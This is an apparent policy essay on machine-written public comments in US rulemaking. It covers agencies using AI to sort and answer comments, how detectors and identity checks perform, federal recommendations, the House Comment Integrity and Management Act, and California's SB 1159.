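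There is very little evidence on whether the public trusts a consultation less when models wrote many of the comments. No published survey seems to have asked people whether agencies should discount such comments, or how they would react if a filter discarded their own. In the closest experiments, which did not measure public trust, state legislators replied to GPT-3's letters about as often as to human ones, and petitions did not get more support when their writers had access to an AI writing tool.

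Dylan Plummer, a campaign adviser at the Sierra Club, predicts in Planning Magazine that the more AI comments agencies receive, the less credible all comments will become, and that new safeguards will then discourage people from commenting. His organisation has a stake, since it supported the rules that the Southern California emails opposed. Researchers could test his prediction by describing one real rulemaking to several thousand people and telling randomly chosen groups that models had written none, a fifth or half of the comments. They would also tell some groups that the agency had filtered out suspected AI comments and removed some human ones by mistake. They would then ask everyone whether the decision was fair.

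### The record that a judge reads

A court can throw out a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment, so an opponent of the rule can gain by filing many plausible objections and hoping that staff overlook one. Law firms could always do this at their hourly rates, but a language model can list dozens of objections for almost nothing. Most would be weak, and the agency needs to answer only those that matter to its decision, but staff would have to read them all to find those.

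Invented material is also a risk for the agency. If the agency relies on a study that doesn't exist, an opponent who looks up the reference can argue in court that the agency never checked its evidence.

An AI agent that filed comments without anyone asking it to would raise the question of who counts as "interested persons" under the Administrative Procedure Act much more directly than the nurse does, because she is clearly a person whatever software she used.

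### When models read the comments as well

Several US agencies are using or testing AI to manage comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses comments with a generative AI tool. The IRS is considering one, and CFO Brew reports that the agency's lawyers are checking whether using it would meet the legal requirements for reviewing comments.

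GAO's auditors also used a language model, to summarise public suggestions for the IRS's 2025–26 regulatory priorities as five areas of concern, and found that the IRS's plan had addressed all five. One of the five, "Clarifying employee benefit and insurance regulations", is so broad that the match doesn't show whether the IRS dealt with any particular suggestion.

Courts require more detail than this. Suppose an agency receives 30,000 distinct comments and must answer points raised in 300 of them. A model that finds 95% of the 300 misses 15, and one missed comment may be enough for a lawsuit. Staff would miss some too. The agency could check the model by reading 1,000 comments at random, but these would include only about ten of the 300, too few to show whether the model finds 95% or 85%. It would need a much larger sample, or one chosen to include more of the technical comments.

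Tara Aida argues in *Ticking the Boxes*, an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, that using a model to draft responses to comments risks more than inaccuracy. The duty to respond improves rules because answering a critic in writing can make an official notice a flaw. A model can produce a detailed response without anyone having thought about the criticism. The public might conclude from such a response that officials had considered the comments carefully, even if nobody had read the best ones in full.

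A critic could answer that officials often commit to a rule before the comments arrive, and that their own replies can be perfunctory. Aida accepts that this may happen but thinks AI would make it worse. An employee told to rebut every objection may start to have doubts while writing, but this probably won't happen if a model is told to "rebut and reject all critical comments". Her argument depends on how often drafting changes an official's mind, and she offers no data on that. She notes only that courts have a test for final rules that depart too far from the proposal, which suggests that agencies do sometimes change their proposals.

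Aida fears that if commenters also use models, the process could become machines exchanging text with no real human involvement. In the simplest case, a commenter types one line, a model expands it to two pages, and the agency's model reduces those pages to one line. The official reads what the commenter typed only if neither model makes a mistake, and in that case a one-line form would have worked just as well.

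Officials could also use a model to discard unwelcome views. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy group, told Government Executive that he worries about this because of how research grants were reviewed. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether individual humanities grants fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to cut. Walter says officials could as easily tell a model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. He gave no example of an agency doing so.

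Courts would probably accept AI for sorting comments more readily than for writing the replies, since contractors sorted comments for years. Lauren McFerran, who directs a technology institute for the union federation AFL-CIO, said at the same event that judges look for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision, and that an advanced AI system may hide the steps between them. A challenger would first have to find out that the agency had used a model. American courts normally presume officials considered the material they claim to have considered, so undisclosed AI use could easily survive a lawsuit.

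Aida therefore wants agencies to disclose when they use AI in notice and comment, and perhaps the models and prompts as well. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Nicholas Caputo (2026) goes further, proposing that the record for each decision include a file on every AI system the agency used, covering its purpose, version, testing and monitoring. Judges would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. He also expects AI to help the public and the courts examine large records, such as the 700,000 comments on a recent air-quality standard. An opponent's model might find a comment that the agency's model had overlooked.

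### What each remedy would catch

A disclosure box is easy to add to the comment form, and officials would learn something from it about how honest commenters use AI. But forgers would leave it blank, and so would many honest people, judging by scientific papers, where disclosures are rare even though AI use is common.

Identity checks differ in how many fake comments they stop and how many real people they put off. In 2024, Revesz wrote that Regulations.gov used reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from automated programs. This can stop simple scripts like those suspected in the British vaping consultation, but it gives less protection as AI agents get better at using websites. Asking for a ZIP code, an idea in Planning Magazine, puts off few people but also stops few campaigns, since a company with a list of names probably has the addresses too. Requiring official identification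 would stop most invented people, but it would also deter anyone who fears an employer or the government and exclude anyone without documents. Nader Afzalan, a planning researcher, suggests having commenters prove who they are and then letting them appear anonymously.

The best test for stolen names is to ask a random sample of the listed senders whether they sent the comments. If 10% of the names are false and staff reach 30 randomly chosen senders, the chance of finding no false ones is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. To detect a rate of 1% as reliably, they would need to reach about 300. Staff have to ask while people still remember what they sent, and they can't check anonymous comments this way.

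Detectors do the most damage when an agency uses them to filter comments. Suppose people write 10,000 comments without AI, and the agency runs a detector with a 2% false positive rate. The detector wrongly flags 200 of them. If the agency discards flagged comments, it ignores what those 200 people wrote, and any of them may have raised a point that it was legally required to answer. If the agency also receives 1,000 machine-written comments and the detector catches 850, it discards 1,050 comments in total, almost one in five of which people wrote without AI.

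A better detector would wrongly flag far fewer people. Nakajima and Mizuno measured a false-positive rate of one in 5,000 for Pangram on older abstracts, and at that rate only about two of the 10,000 people would lose their comments. But Pangram also missed most of the newest model's rewrites in that test, so filtering with it would remove comments from people using familiar chatbots and let through a campaign using a newer one. An agency can reasonably use a detector to estimate how many comments models wrote, provided it doesn't use the result to decide which comments to read.

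| Remedy | The nurse has a model translate her comment | The nurse sends what a one-line prompt produced | A campaign invents people | A campaign uses real people's names without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure box | if she ticks it | if she ticks it | no | no |
| reCAPTCHA | no | no | only if a program submits the comments | only if a program submits the comments |
| Official identification | no | no | mostly | mostly |
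| Confirming a random sample | no | no | yes, if staff follow up names they can't reach | yes |
| Detector | sometimes | often | only if a model wrote the text | only if a model wrote the text |

The nurse is a real person who means what she sent in both of her cases, so an agency gains little by catching her. In the two campaign cases, someone is deceiving the agency, and the agency may not be able to tell from the wording of the letters.

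A randomly chosen panel avoids the problem of volume because nobody can volunteer for it. If the Southern California board had polled 1,000 randomly chosen residents and most had answered, it would have known the share opposed to the heater rules to within about three percentage points. A smaller group could have spent a day discussing the proposal with experts. Neither would have found the plumber who knows that the new heat pumps don't fit in older flats, so a panel can't replace an open call for comments. Panel members can also use a chatbot to form their opinions, unless they meet in person.

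### Federal recommendations and the House bill

The main federal advice on machine-written comments is still what ACUS recommended in 2021, before ChatGPT. In April 2026, ACUS began looking for consultants for a new project on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including with AI, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). Its full membership is due to consider recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028. ACUS also asked the public for views on the subject in October 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions*.

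GAO recommended in July that the Treasury and the IRS write a policy for identifying and documenting mass comments, including those written with AI. The IRS had no such policy. The Treasury agreed with two of the report's six recommendations and disagreed with the other four.

Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Comment Integrity and Management Act. The version the House oversight committee approved, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), requires agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. They must also label mass comments and publish a policy on mass and computer-generated ones. The verification concerns who submits a comment, so the nurse's one-line letter passes if she sends it herself. It is less clear how an agency should treat a platform that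 forwards emails for people who agreed to send them.

The bill would also have GAO report, within two years of enactment, how prevalent computer-generated comments are and how prevalent they are likely to be five years later. This could produce the first official estimate, but GAO would have trouble making it because the bill, like ACUS, defines a computer-generated comment by the source of its substance. Detectors can't identify that source, so GAO would also need to survey commenters.

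The bill defines comments as submissions on proposed rules. That definition excludes responses to requests for information, such as the one for the AI Action Plan, and therefore much of what the public has told the federal government about AI.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would have let agencies post a single copy of a mass comment, marked with the number of matching submissions. The committee's version dropped both that option and the count. The count would have helped researchers, but they also need the other copies to see how a campaign varied its wording.

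Higgins said in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that he had changed the bill to address Democrats' concerns and that nobody should oppose it. According to Legis1, the committee approved it on 22 July 2026 by 24 votes to 19, with all voting Republicans in favour and all voting Democrats against. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed no further action as of August. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

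### California's SB 1159

California has gone further. Its Assembly passed Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, by 74 votes to 0, and the Senate agreed to the final version by 37 to 0 (LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026)). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and like most California laws signed that year, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

*SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) provides that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under California's laws on rulemaking, open meetings, public records, environmental review and the coast. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) mentions only the part about comments at local government meetings. People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency, including as assistive technology, if the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with one person's ordinary participation.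 The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency, but that section sets no penalty of its own.

Cities and counties supported the bill. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed it, arguing that it created barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. The Assembly committee then proposed the amendments that protect people's own use of AI and ban false representation. These address much of the objection about barriers, because the nurse can have a chatbot write her whole comment and the agency can't treat it as coming from a machine.

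The objection about fraud is harder to answer. The law lets agencies check for AI with the free detection tools that large AI companies must provide under another California law. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them in June, those tools cover audio, images and video. They might expose a fake speaker on a video call but would be no use on a written comment. (Newsom signed changes to that law on the same day, so the tools' scope may have changed.)

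The limit on volume applies to each person, so a campaign in which 20,000 supporters each approve one AI-written email stays within it. The ban on false representation applies only to someone who uses AI, which the law defines as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. An ordinary program that inserts names into a template doesn't do that. The people who faked millions of net neutrality comments in 2017 would probably have fallen outside the ban, though other laws against impersonation could still apply. The Southern California campaign, which Cabaldon gave as a reason for the bill, would probably also have fallen outside the ban if CiviClick is right that the campaign used no AI.
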